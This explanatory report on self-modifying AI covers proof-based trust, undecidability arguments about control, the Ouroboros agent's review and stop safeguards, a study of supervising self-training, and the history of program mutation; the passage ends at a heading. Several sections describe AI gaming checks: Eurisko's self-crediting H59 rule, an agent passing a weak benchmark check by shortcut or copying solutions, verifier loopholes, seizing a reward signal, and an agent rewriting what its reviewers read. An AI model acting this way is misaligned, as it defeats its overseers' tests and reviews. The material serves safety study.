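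Fallenstein proposed hiding the descent with a method called parametric polymorphism, in which the agent reasons about an unspecified whole number κ instead of a definite level such as 100. When its successor proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude the same statement about κ − 1. Trust still falls by one step, but κ never takes a definite value, so the successor's rule has exactly the same form as the agent's and the series can continue. The solution is partial and has several known limitations.

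Too much trust also causes errors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent must press a button once, on any day. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will. Since it trusts that proof, it doesn't press the button today. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, reports that existing methods handle both this paradox and Löb's obstacle but are unsatisfactory.

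A third approach replaces certainty with probability. An agent that reasons with probabilities can judge that its successor's conclusions are very likely right without having to prove that they always are. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's obstacle does not apply to such agents, but he did not show that they would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on such approval for agents that maximise expected utility. This trust is only as good as the agent's probabilities, so a small chance of error can recur with every change, which is what Yudkowsky wanted proof to prevent.

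Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters in practice. Some argue that a system able to redesign itself might also be able to solve the trust problem. Those on MIRI's side reply that a system could become good at designing powerful successors before it becomes good at judging whether they share its goals. A simpler approach is for people to install a small proof checker that the system cannot change. The system then never has to approve a new standard of proof, and Löb's theorem does not stop people from trusting the checker. This gives up the Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite everything, but today's coding agents already lack that freedom because their designers fix the rules of selection.

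### Whether anyone can prove that a useful change is useful

*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* uses testing instead of proof, on the grounds that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes would help. To prove that the new editing tool from the earlier example will increase the number of repaired bugs, a system needs axioms about which bug reports will arrive and about what the foundation model will do once it has the tool. Without those axioms, even a perfect theorem prover could not derive the result. The model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody has a formal description of it short enough to reason with.

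Finding proofs is a separate difficulty. Schmidhuber's searcher assigns an initial probability P(w) to each proof-writing program w. In phase i, it runs every program whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A program with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. If w would find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber proves that this is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is 1/P(w). With ten equally likely instructions, a particular program of 30 instructions has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Even if that program found the proof in 30 steps, the search could take about a million years on a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second.

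AI has greatly reduced this second difficulty. A foundation model trained on many earlier proofs is far more likely than blind enumeration to produce sensible attempts. If one in a thousand of its attempts is a correct proof, it will need about a thousand attempts on average. The model does not have to be trustworthy, because a separate checker rejects every faulty attempt. By late 2026, AI systems had written machine-checked proofs that settled major open problems in mathematics.

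Dafny and Lean are two widely used tools for proving that programs are correct. In Dafny, a programmer specifies what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards, and an automatic solver called Z3 tries to prove that the code meets this specification. Lean usually requires a more explicit proof, which a small program checks step by step. Writing specifications and proofs has traditionally taken a lot of effort and expertise, as Wesselink notes in a review of earlier research in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026). Models now do some of this work, including writing auxiliary theorems and loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), a model turns a plain-language description of a problem into candidate Dafny programs, and the verifier filters out those it cannot prove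 correct.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that strong results on formal mathematics need not carry over to verified code, for which Lean has only a handful of benchmarks. Much of the work on code has also used small exercises. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, the programs in two Dafny collections averaged 19 lines, and the descriptions given to models rarely exceeded 50 words. In 2026, researchers moved on to harder material. *VeriContest* (2026) uses programming competition problems, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses real software issues, which are much closer to what a self-modifying coding agent works on.

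Some of the most important parts of a self-modifying system may need only nineteen lines of code. A function that replaces one passage of text can be that short, and so can a check that blocks an agent from writing outside its own folder. A system could require a proof for every change to such parts and use tests to find out whether the change as a whole is useful. This compromise gives up Schmidhuber's demand for proven benefit but keeps much of what Yudkowsky wanted, since his argument concerned the changes that could do lasting harm. It becomes easier to apply every year as proof-writing improves. Better proof-writing helps much less with Schmidhuber's demand, because the necessary axioms about the foundation model and its future tasks are still missing.

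### A correct proof of the wrong property

A proof about a program shows that the program meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. If the specification is wrong, a faulty program can still meet it.

Suppose a settings file contains the line "timeout = 30" three times, in sections for three different servers. The agent wants to change only the second to "timeout = 60". Its editing tool receives the file F, the old passage, the new passage and the position of the occurrence to change, and it produces a new file F′. A hurried author might write this specification:

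**Loose:** if F contains the old passage at the given position, then F′ contains the new passage.

A careful author would also protect the rest of the file. Let A be all the text before that position and B all the text after the old passage:

**Strict:** if F = A + old + B, then F′ = A + new + B.

A verifier would give these results for three possible tools:

| What the tool does | Loose | Strict |
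|---|---|---|
| Replaces only the chosen occurrence | Proved | Proved |
| Replaces every occurrence | Proved | Not provable |
| Deletes the whole file and writes only the new passage | Proved | Not provable |

Under the loose specification, the tool that changes all three servers and the tool that destroys the file both get valid proofs. A better prover or a more reliable checker would not help, because the proofs contain no mistakes. The strict specification catches both faults but places no condition on the log, so a tool could edit the file correctly and record the wrong line.

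Specifications still make inspection easier. A reviewer can read one line about A and B more carefully than a long program, and once that line is right, it covers every possible file. This helps less if the same model writes both the program and the specification, because the same misunderstanding can then affect both.

An AI system may also find ways to satisfy a verifier without proving anything. Dafny allows a programmer to declare a statement true without proof, to switch off verification for part of a program, and to mark code as belonging to an outside library that the verifier does not examine. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a study of how AI-written verified code fails, cites the Dafny manual on all three. These features have legitimate uses, but a system rewarded when the verifier reports success could misuse any of them. People can search for uses of these features automatically,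 but they have no comparable way to find a specification that leaves out something they wanted.

The gap between a specification and what its designer intended is widest when the specification must capture a system's whole purpose. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain two-bit input reads 11. The designer presumably intends this signal to mean the machine has done something useful. If the machine could take over the device that sends the signal, it might prove that doing so would maximise its reward, and the proof would be correct under its axioms.

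## The case that control is impossible in general, and the case that engineering can secure it

Tests miss rare faults, and a proof shows only that code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Some researchers conclude that nobody can fully control an advanced system that rewrites itself. Others conclude that designers should build in a few parts that no later version can change, instead of trying to predict every version.

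### Yampolskiy's argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that control is impossible in general. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how people could stay safely in control of an intelligence greater than their own. Computer scientists normally find out whether a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, and he found no proof or rigorous argument that this one can be.

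Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also control anything simpler. He accepts that people might fail in the hardest case and still control simpler systems. He gives the example of a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, which people can verify from its source code and control completely.

Part of his argument does not depend on computing. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes orders literally stops at once, even on a highway. A car with common sense pulls over at the first safe place. A car that guesses at intentions drives on to a rest stop because it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet. A car that does not wait for orders stops at a gym because it judges that a workout would be good for the passenger. Each successive car protects the passenger better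 against bad orders but gives the passenger less say. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both safety and control, because people in control may give contradictory or malicious orders, and a machine that overrides such orders is itself in control.

This is a good argument against expecting control to make AI safe, but a much weaker argument that control is impossible. A passenger who can always stop the car has control of it, even when the order to stop is foolish.

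Yampolskiy agrees that research can make AI safer, but he thinks partial safety is worth little when one failure could end humanity. He also quotes his opponents at length. Yudkowsky objects that calling the problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it has no solution, so the pessimists need a proof that control is impossible to answer both objections.

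### Rice's theorem and the stop control

The theorem they use most often comes from the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, who published it in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states it in symbols. Let φₓ be the function that program number x computes, and let P be a set of acceptable functions. Then no algorithm decides membership of

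I_P = { x : φₓ ∈ P }

unless P is empty or contains every computable function.

The proof rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose an algorithm H could. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

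Now suppose that somebody has a perfect checker for the property "this program never disables its stop control". Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run T on I in a simulation that has no access to the stop control.
2. If that run ends, disable the stop control.

Suppose a program Q disables its stop control exactly when another program T halts on input I. A checker that could always tell whether a program keeps its stop control would approve Q if T runs forever and reject it if T halts. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so nobody can build it.

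The result rules out a checker that always finishes, never makes a mistake and gives a verdict on every program. A designer can still build a useful checker by giving up any one of these properties. For instance, a checker could search for up to an hour for a proof that a program leaves its stop control alone, and reject the program if it finds none. Every program it approved would be safe in that respect, provided the checker's axioms are true, but it would also reject many harmless programs. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge. A three-line program that prints the date, for example, clearly will not disable anything.

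### Containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the same construction to harm. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R, given the state of the world D as input, would hurt people. A second function would run R only if Harm returned "false". They also describe a program that runs T on I and then carries out an explicitly harmful procedure. A perfect Harm function would again solve the halting problem, even with a flawless definition of harm.

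Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its input can be arbitrarily complex. Any T can then be supplied as part of D, so the problem stays undecidable even for a single fixed R. Under these assumptions, a designer cannot avoid the result by replying that only one machine needs containing and that it could be an easy case.

The busy beaver shows how hard small programs can be to analyze. It is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting among all machines with a given number of states. The best five-state machine known in 2016 halted after 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had not settled whether about 40 others ever halt. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a machine-checked proof. Programs small enough to fit on an index card had gone unsolved for decades, yet people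 resolved every one of them without a general method.

The containment result also depends on a strict definition, under which a machine is containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. The theorem does not rule out strategies that sometimes block harmless actions, such as a timer that cuts the power every midnight, which requires no prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are safe for practical purposes, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

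Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies to them more directly. Fox builds a separate formalism for machine traits, such as being contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to decide whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. Deciding this is therefore not necessarily impossible, but Fox does not show that it is possible. Fox thinks a proof may well be achievable for particular systems and particular requirements, such as people being able to switch a machine off.

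Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. Gumbau Mezquita, who is firmly pessimistic about control, notes that the theorem leaves questions about a program's structure decidable, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. An engineer can likewise check whether a program has permission to write to the file that holds its stop control, because that depends on how the computer is set up.

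### Building only programs that can be checked

Designers do not have to accept arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose starting from a finite set of components and operations proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This produces an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantee, so nobody has to analyse a finished system from scratch.

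They assume a judge, a program that reads an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, a checker could run the judge on all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, but the check is impractical because a prompt of 1,000 characters at eight bits each allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ inputs.

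Their practical alternative is to run the judge while the system operates. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default that the judge accepts. The guarantee then holds however the network produces its outputs, so nobody needs to understand the network. This approach requires extra computation and loses some useful answers.

The guarantee can fail when the network runs inside an agent, because an agent calls its model repeatedly and nothing ensures that it ever finishes. The judge also assesses one output at a time, so it could approve ten edits that are each harmless but together damage a program. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, which at least makes the complete run checkable in principle. They stress that halting does not make a system aligned. Their proposal also depends on the judge,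 which people still have to write, and they regard writing it as the main practical difficulty.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs for a different reason. Formal verification works for tasks such as train scheduling, but they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

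### When a change leaves the checked class

Even a useful restricted system may not stay restricted if it writes its own next version, as Gumbau Mezquita argues in reply to Melo and colleagues. A checker can in principle search every possibility for any one finite system. But Boris Trakhtenbrot published a proof in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite configurations, and a system free to rewrite itself might turn into any of them. A real computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of configurations, but far too many to search.

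Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function Φ that maps each program x to its next version Φ(x). He proves that under certain conditions on Φ, mainly that it makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can tell for every x whether Φ preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status under Φ, which is a property of what a program computes.

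He concludes from this that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe and decide whether its next version will also be safe. That does not follow, because the theorem also covers programs that were unsafe to begin with. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change leaves it with an answer for at most one input. The change makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for all of them.

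A different construction does support his conclusion. It uses a collection of programs that are all harmless today, each of which stores some other program T as data. An upgrade replaces each of them with a program that runs T and then disables the stop control, so the new version is unsafe exactly when its T halts. No algorithm can determine in advance which of these programs will become unsafe, although all of them would pass an inspection of their current behaviour.

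The difficulty again comes from allowing every kind of upgrade. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem need not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but he notes that the system would then lose some of its capacity to improve. Designers could also make the system halt after each change until a checker has approved the new version. This would delay the system, perhaps greatly, because the hardest checks are impractically slow. If the system instead keeps running during the check, it acts in the world on unchecked code.

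He also rejects using one advanced AI to check another, because a supervisor able to represent everything a general system might do would have to be general too, and so would need its own supervisor. This argument assumes that the supervisor must understand the system's entire behaviour and that the supervisor also modifies itself. Neither is true of a small, fixed proof checker, which only checks a proof that the system has to supply.

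Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is simpler. Suppose version t of a system is right on inputs 0 to t and wrong on every later one, and testers try only inputs 0 to t. Every version then passes all its tests despite being faulty. He does not claim that such a sequence would arise by accident, but selecting versions by their test scores makes one more likely.

Both sides therefore agree that no checker can handle every program and that people can check suitably restricted ones. They disagree about whether a restricted system would be capable enough to be worth building, and no theorem in computability can settle that.

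### Fixing what the system may not change

Engineers who think they can secure enough control try to limit what the next version can reach and to keep the power to refuse, undo or stop it, rather than to foresee what it will do. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed recent example, describing the design and record of a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own harness, including the core. Yampolskiy is a co-author, which fits his view that people can make AI safer without making it completely safe.

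One copy of the agent, named Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. About 3,600 people had talked to it by web chat, voice call, email and other channels. These users can report faults and suggest features, but Hope chooses which changes to make and can start work on one without a human prompt. It had made 1,085 self-modification commits, which are changes to its own code saved permanently in its version history.

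The design separates a launcher from a repository. The launcher starts, supervises and stops the agent. The repository holds everything the agent may develop, including its tools and prompts, and also the code that runs reviews. The owner chooses how much of the repository the agent can change. In "light" mode it can edit none of it. In "advanced" mode it can edit ordinary files but not the ones that govern it. In "pro" mode it can also edit protected files if the change passes review, so part of the protection in this mode depends on how good the reviewers are.

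When Razzhigaev and colleagues ran Ouroboros on public benchmarks, they switched off self-modification, used the official scoring programs and recorded every attempt in logs that allow additions but not deletions. These measures protect the score from tampering but don't correct for a weak test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the agent passed 387 of 445 trials, but an audit of the logs found that in one of those passes it had used a shortcut to satisfy a weak check without completing the task. On SWE-bench Pro, both Ouroboros and the rival agent Codex sometimes found the reference solution through a web search or the version history, and an evaluator counts a copied solution as correct even when no one has tampered with it.

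**Isolated execution.** In Ouroboros, helper agents that write code work in separate copies and cannot commit changes to the live system. Isolation fails when an agent can reach files or machines that its designers thought were out of reach. In one set of benchmark runs, the agent inherited access to the operator's home directory, so it could leave files on the operator's desktop. In another, a virtual machine's address changed after a reset but the agent kept using the old one, so parallel runs could act on the wrong machine. Razzhigaev and colleagues corrected both faults but say that isolating files completely would require a stronger sandbox. An agent whose work includes answering email also cannot be completely isolated.

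**Separate approval.** Each change to Ouroboros first goes through automatic checks. The system then computes a fingerprint of the change, a short code that changes if the text does, and sends the change to a panel of AI models for review. Afterward it recomputes the fingerprint and aborts if the two differ, so the repository receives the same text the reviewers saw. If too few reviewers respond, the change cannot count as cleanly approved.

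By August 2026, Hope had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the panel had recently been blocking 63.5% of them, so the review is more than a formality. But the block rate does not measure how many approved changes contained faults or how many blocked ones were sound. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent. If three reviewers each missed a certain kind of fault 20% of the time, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time if their misses were independent, but 20% of the time, no better than a single reviewer, if they had exactly the same blind spot.

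Approval also covers only the changes people submit for review. Ouroboros can choose which foundation model it runs on, and a new model can alter the agent's abilities, its costs and which requests it refuses without any edit to the harness. Its designers therefore audit a model switch as a configuration change.

One of Hope's own repairs shows why the review code needs special care. Its in-depth reviews of itself kept failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model. Hope replaced the code that assembles this material with a version that ranks files by how closely the rest of the program is connected to them and keeps the total within the limit. The repair was sensible and passed review, but it meant that the agent had rewritten the code that selects what its reviewers read. A fault in the ranking could keep them from seeing another faulty file.

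**Versioned rollback.** The repository keeps its full history, so an operator can restore any earlier reviewed version, and Ouroboros skips a new review to make recovery quick. Rollback cannot recover work that was never saved. Nearly all the files in an unsaved working copy once disappeared, and a separate rescue mechanism was needed. Restoring old code also does not reverse what the faulty version did in the meantime. Hope's email channel carried 5,507 messages, and the operator cannot recall the ones it sent. A wrong conclusion that a faulty version wrote into the agent's memory could also survive unless the operator restores the memory too.

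The launcher reads the operator's stop command before the agent processes it and then ends every process. The spending limit is also outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools. Members of the public cannot directly trigger a restart or a commit. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no episode in which the agent resisted shutdown, but they followed only one lineage, and a more capable system might behave differently. A stop command helps only if somebody sees a reason to use it in time. Fox gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm where a faulty algorithm lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

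Of these measures, isolation and the spending limit matter most for undetected faults because they work even when nobody has noticed a problem, whereas rollback and the stop command do nothing until somebody does.

### Supervising part of the process

Hope's commits averaged almost seven a day, which one attentive person could perhaps read. Nobody could read every step of a system that trains on thousands of its own attempts, so it matters how much supervision is enough. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this question on two systems that change their own weights, Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero. In both, one part invents tasks, another solves them and a program checks the answers. The results determine how the weights change.

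Shi and colleagues added a supervisor that can comment on five phases of each step: the proposed task, the plan, the reasoning, the output and the result of the check. It points out errors, risks and wasted effort but never supplies a correct answer. A summary of its comments goes into the system's instructions for the next step. The supervisor was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the models it supervised had between 3 and 14 billion. No person took part in the supervision, although the first version of the paper, *Towards Healthy Evolution*, described it as a simulation of human supervision.

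They compared each original model with three trained versions: one that trained itself in the usual way, one that also had a fixed safety prompt, and one with the supervisor reviewing everything. The table gives the share of 41 test cases in which each model resisted reward hacking. In each case, the model reads records of past interactions in which shortcuts earned high ratings, then has to handle a new request.

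| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 3B coder | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B coder | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Absolute Zero, 14B coder | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| R-Zero, 4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
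| R-Zero, 8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

Self-training made five of the six models more prone to reward hacking, and the supervisor reversed at least part of that change in all five. Even with the supervisor, three of the six models were still less resistant to reward hacking than before self-training. Each test case counts for 2.4 percentage points, so the differences for the Absolute Zero coders come from three cases or fewer. The R-Zero results are much harder to attribute to chance.

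The supervisor also made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests. For the larger R-Zero model, the share of such requests that succeeded fell from 12.8% to 7.9%, compared with 11.2% for the fixed prompt. Across all six models and five measures of coding, mathematics and safety, the supervised version beat the fixed prompt in 25 of 30 comparisons. Any loss of ability compared with ordinary self-training was small, with the largest drop being 1.8 points in mathematics.

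Shi and colleagues then removed the comments on one phase at a time. Removing the comments on the results of the check lowered scores by 14.3% on average, while removing those on any other phase lowered them by between 1.7% and 6.2%. So the supervisor's value came largely from the program that checks the answers, and a fault in that program would probably mislead the supervisor as well.

They also varied how much the supervisor reviewed, and found that reviewing 30% to 40% of the material gave most of the benefit. This is encouraging for human supervisors, whose time is scarce, but this supervisor was larger than the models it supervised, and a person overseeing an advanced AI would not have that advantage. Partial review is also better at catching repeated mistakes than single ones. A reviewer who reads a random 30% of the material has about a 97% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs ten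 times, but only a 30% chance of seeing one that occurs once.

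## Do random changes to programs produce anything useful?

Trial and selection works only if some of the changes are useful. Everyday programming suggests that random changes would not be useful, since a single wrong character can stop a program from running. Researchers have tested this since the 1950s, and their results depended heavily on what they changed and how they scored the outcome.

### Random machine code

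In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried making random changes to machine code. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler machine named Herman, whose programs had 64 instructions. A "Teacher" gave Herman a problem and checked the answer, and a "Learner" rewrote the program. One problem was to take two bits from memory, compute their AND (1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0) and store the result in an assigned place.

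The Learner started from random instructions, and its only feedback was whether each run succeeded. Friedberg explained in 1958 that it compared the possible instructions for each location and chose the one most often associated with success. It therefore scored each instruction separately, even though each run produced a single result for all 64 locations.

On one of the simplest tasks, the machine failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded. It eventually solved the problems it was given, but The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) quotes Friedberg as saying "I am not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was about as close to his goal as the first person to see paper stick to a comb was to inventing radio.

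The AI researcher Marvin Minsky was harsher in 1961. He pointed out that the Learner had taken on the order of 1,000 times longer than it would have taken to find a working program by writing a completely new random one for every trial. Minsky blamed the way the Learner assigned credit to individual instructions. Instructions work in groups, and one that is useful next to a certain neighbour may be useless next to another, so the Learner could learn little from each instruction's individual record. Making small changes was also a problem. Changing one instruction in a failing program almost always gives another failing program, and with only success or failure as feedback, the Learner could not tell whether it was getting closer.

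In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed the design and gave the machine some useful instructions to start with, after which it did only slightly worse than chance. They also ran versions that didn't score individual instructions, and concluded that such scoring can help. Minsky disagreed, arguing that each modification had only made the search take bigger, more random jumps, which would bring any bad learner closer to chance. He was right to use chance as the standard, because a method that does worse than random guessing has not shown that it learns anything.

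Friedberg and colleagues did succeed with one approach in their 1959 work, which was to divide problems into parts and have the machine solve the easier parts first. Suppose two independent tasks each take 300,000 random trials on average. If only a program that does both counts as a success, the search will take about 300,000², or 90 billion, trials. If the machine can solve the first task and keep the solution before starting the second, it will need about 600,000. Most of the benefit comes from feedback on partial success.

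### Small changes in a language that fits

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had much more success by changing code whose parts had meaning. His 1976 program AM explored elementary mathematics. It stored each concept as a short definition in the programming language Lisp and altered the definitions, for example by removing an argument or substituting one function for another. AM used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to guide the changes and assess whether the results were interesting.

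A program can define two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. If a change deletes the comparison of first elements, the program still goes through both lists but checks only that they end together. It now tests whether two lists have the same length, which is a step toward the concept of number.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attributed AM's success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. Lisp has mathematical foundations, so a small change to the text of a definition often produces a related concept that also makes sense. AM stalled because it could not invent new heuristics for the fields it had opened.

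Lenat expected to solve this by applying the same method to the heuristics themselves, but it failed at first. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that changes to heuristics written as large blocks of Lisp almost always produced rules that were useless or worse. In Eurisko, AM's successor, he therefore divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, each holding a small piece of code with a known purpose, a standard format and a typical running time. With this information, Eurisko could make meaningful changes "almost all the time, rather than almost never".

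Eurisko also learned which changes to avoid. It once tried to generalise a heuristic by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version was flagged as potentially relevant much more often but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed, recorded how each performed, and eventually kept two.

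Lenat found that a simulation of biological evolution made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed rapidly when heuristics chose the mutations. In the design of three-dimensional computer chips, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Eurisko also designed the fleets that won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982, after Lenat had entered 146 game concepts by hand. The search for fleet designs took more than 1,000 hours of computing time.

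The results were poorer when Eurisko changed ordinary code, including its own. Lisp has two tests for equality, a fast one that checks whether two items are the same object in memory and a slower one that compares their contents. Eurisko went through its code swapping one for the other. Replacing the fast test with the slow one was usually useless, and the reverse usually introduced a bug, though a few changes were improvements. Lenat had also written the main control loop in a form that Eurisko could modify, and its changes there always caused bugs. He concluded that a large program is in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change is likely to produce an error.

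Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, notes that despite AM's apparent promise, no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. He credits Lenat with finding that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning. That match is hard to maintain because each new concept becomes material for later changes. A system may start with a language that suits its concepts, then gradually build new ones that the language represents poorly.

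### The rule that credited itself

Eurisko gave each of its heuristics a worth between 0 and 1,000, based partly on the discoveries it had helped to make. One of the first rules Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached 999 because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a highly rated conjecture. Lenat could not see what made the rule so good until he watched it run.

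H59 was productive by Eurisko's own measure but worthless by Lenat's, which makes it an early case of reward hacking. It was also hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add there. He eventually put a small section of code outside their reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and tests are likewise outside its agents' reach.

Eurisko also produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be removed. By luck, that heuristic was among the first Eurisko removed. Neither this case nor the previous one required a sophisticated machine.

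### Changes that tests do not notice

Large programs tolerate random changes better than Lenat's remark suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements or machine instructions in 22 programs, which together had more than 150,000 lines of source code and 23,151 tests. They changed only code that the tests ran, since changes elsewhere would have passed automatically. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed every test. The lowest figure for any of the 22 programs was 21.2%.

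Schulte and colleagues call a random change neutral if the program still passes its tests. Careful tests reduced the share of neutral changes only partly, so weak tests do not seem to explain all of them. The share averaged 43.7% for ordinary software, 29.8% for programs that testing researchers had covered with thousands of tests, and 26.7% for four small sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that did not matter, and six did unnecessary extra work.

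Neutral changes help a search by letting it reach improvements through a series of working programs. Suppose an improvement needs two particular edits, each of which arises once in 1,000 random changes, and neither helps alone. If the first edit breaks the program, selection discards it, so both edits have to occur together, which happens about once in a million tries. If the first edit is neutral, the search can keep it, and the second will then take about 1,000 tries on that variant. The variant performs no better than other neutral ones, so the search has to keep many of them to benefit, but it can still need far fewer than a million tries.

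Schulte and colleagues applied one neutral change after another to a sorting program of fewer than 200 machine instructions and obtained working variants 250 changes away from the original. In another experiment, they planted bugs in 11 programs and created 5,000 neutral variants of each without using the tests that would reveal the bugs. For eight of the programs, the random changes removed the bug from at least one variant, which passed the withheld test.

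Harmless changes and changes with hidden faults both pass a test suite when they alter nothing that it checks. Finding no faulty program among 35 variants is reassuring, but even if 8% of all such variants were faulty, a sample of 35 would contain none about one time in twenty. Those variants also came from a tiny program with good tests, whereas the tests for the ordinary software ran only about 38% of the statements on average.

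The share of variants that pass depends heavily on the evaluator. In a further test of the sorting program, 84.8% of variants passed when they only had to compile and run without crashing, compared with about 27% under the proper tests. Roughly two-thirds of the variants that passed the weaker check therefore failed to sort correctly, and a search using that check would have kept them.

### Breeding programs and improving existing ones

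Genetic programming turned random variation into a practical method. *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2008) describes it as breeding a population of programs over many generations through natural selection, mutation and recombination. Recombination exchanges parts of two successful programs. Koza's early programs were Lisp expressions with a branching structure, and he chose their components so that any branch could replace any other and the program would still run. Friedberg's machine had no comparable way to move a useful group of instructions as a unit.

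Koza's team had applied the method to 81 different problems by 1992. The team later used it to design controllers, the devices that keep a machine at a desired speed or temperature. According to an abstract in *John R. Koza—List Of Publications—2000*, some of these had the same function as controllers that people had already patented. Controller design suits this kind of search because a simulation can measure how far each controller lets the machine stray from its target, so a slightly better design gets a slightly better score.

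Genetic improvement makes random edits to software that people have already written. In an early example, William Langdon and Mark Harman applied it to Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program that matches fragments of DNA to a reference genome. Their evolved version was 70 times faster on average and at least as accurate on the DNA data they used. The search started from a working program, and both speed and accuracy were easy to measure. Other researchers used similar edits to repair bugs automatically, but many of the patches passed the tests without correctly fixing the program.

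These successes answer Minsky's criticism only for problems that suit genetic programming, which works when candidate programs are easy to test and partly correct ones score higher than those that fail completely. Neither condition held for writing a large program from scratch, where almost every early attempt scores zero, and genetic programming never became a general way to write software.

### When a foundation model proposes the change

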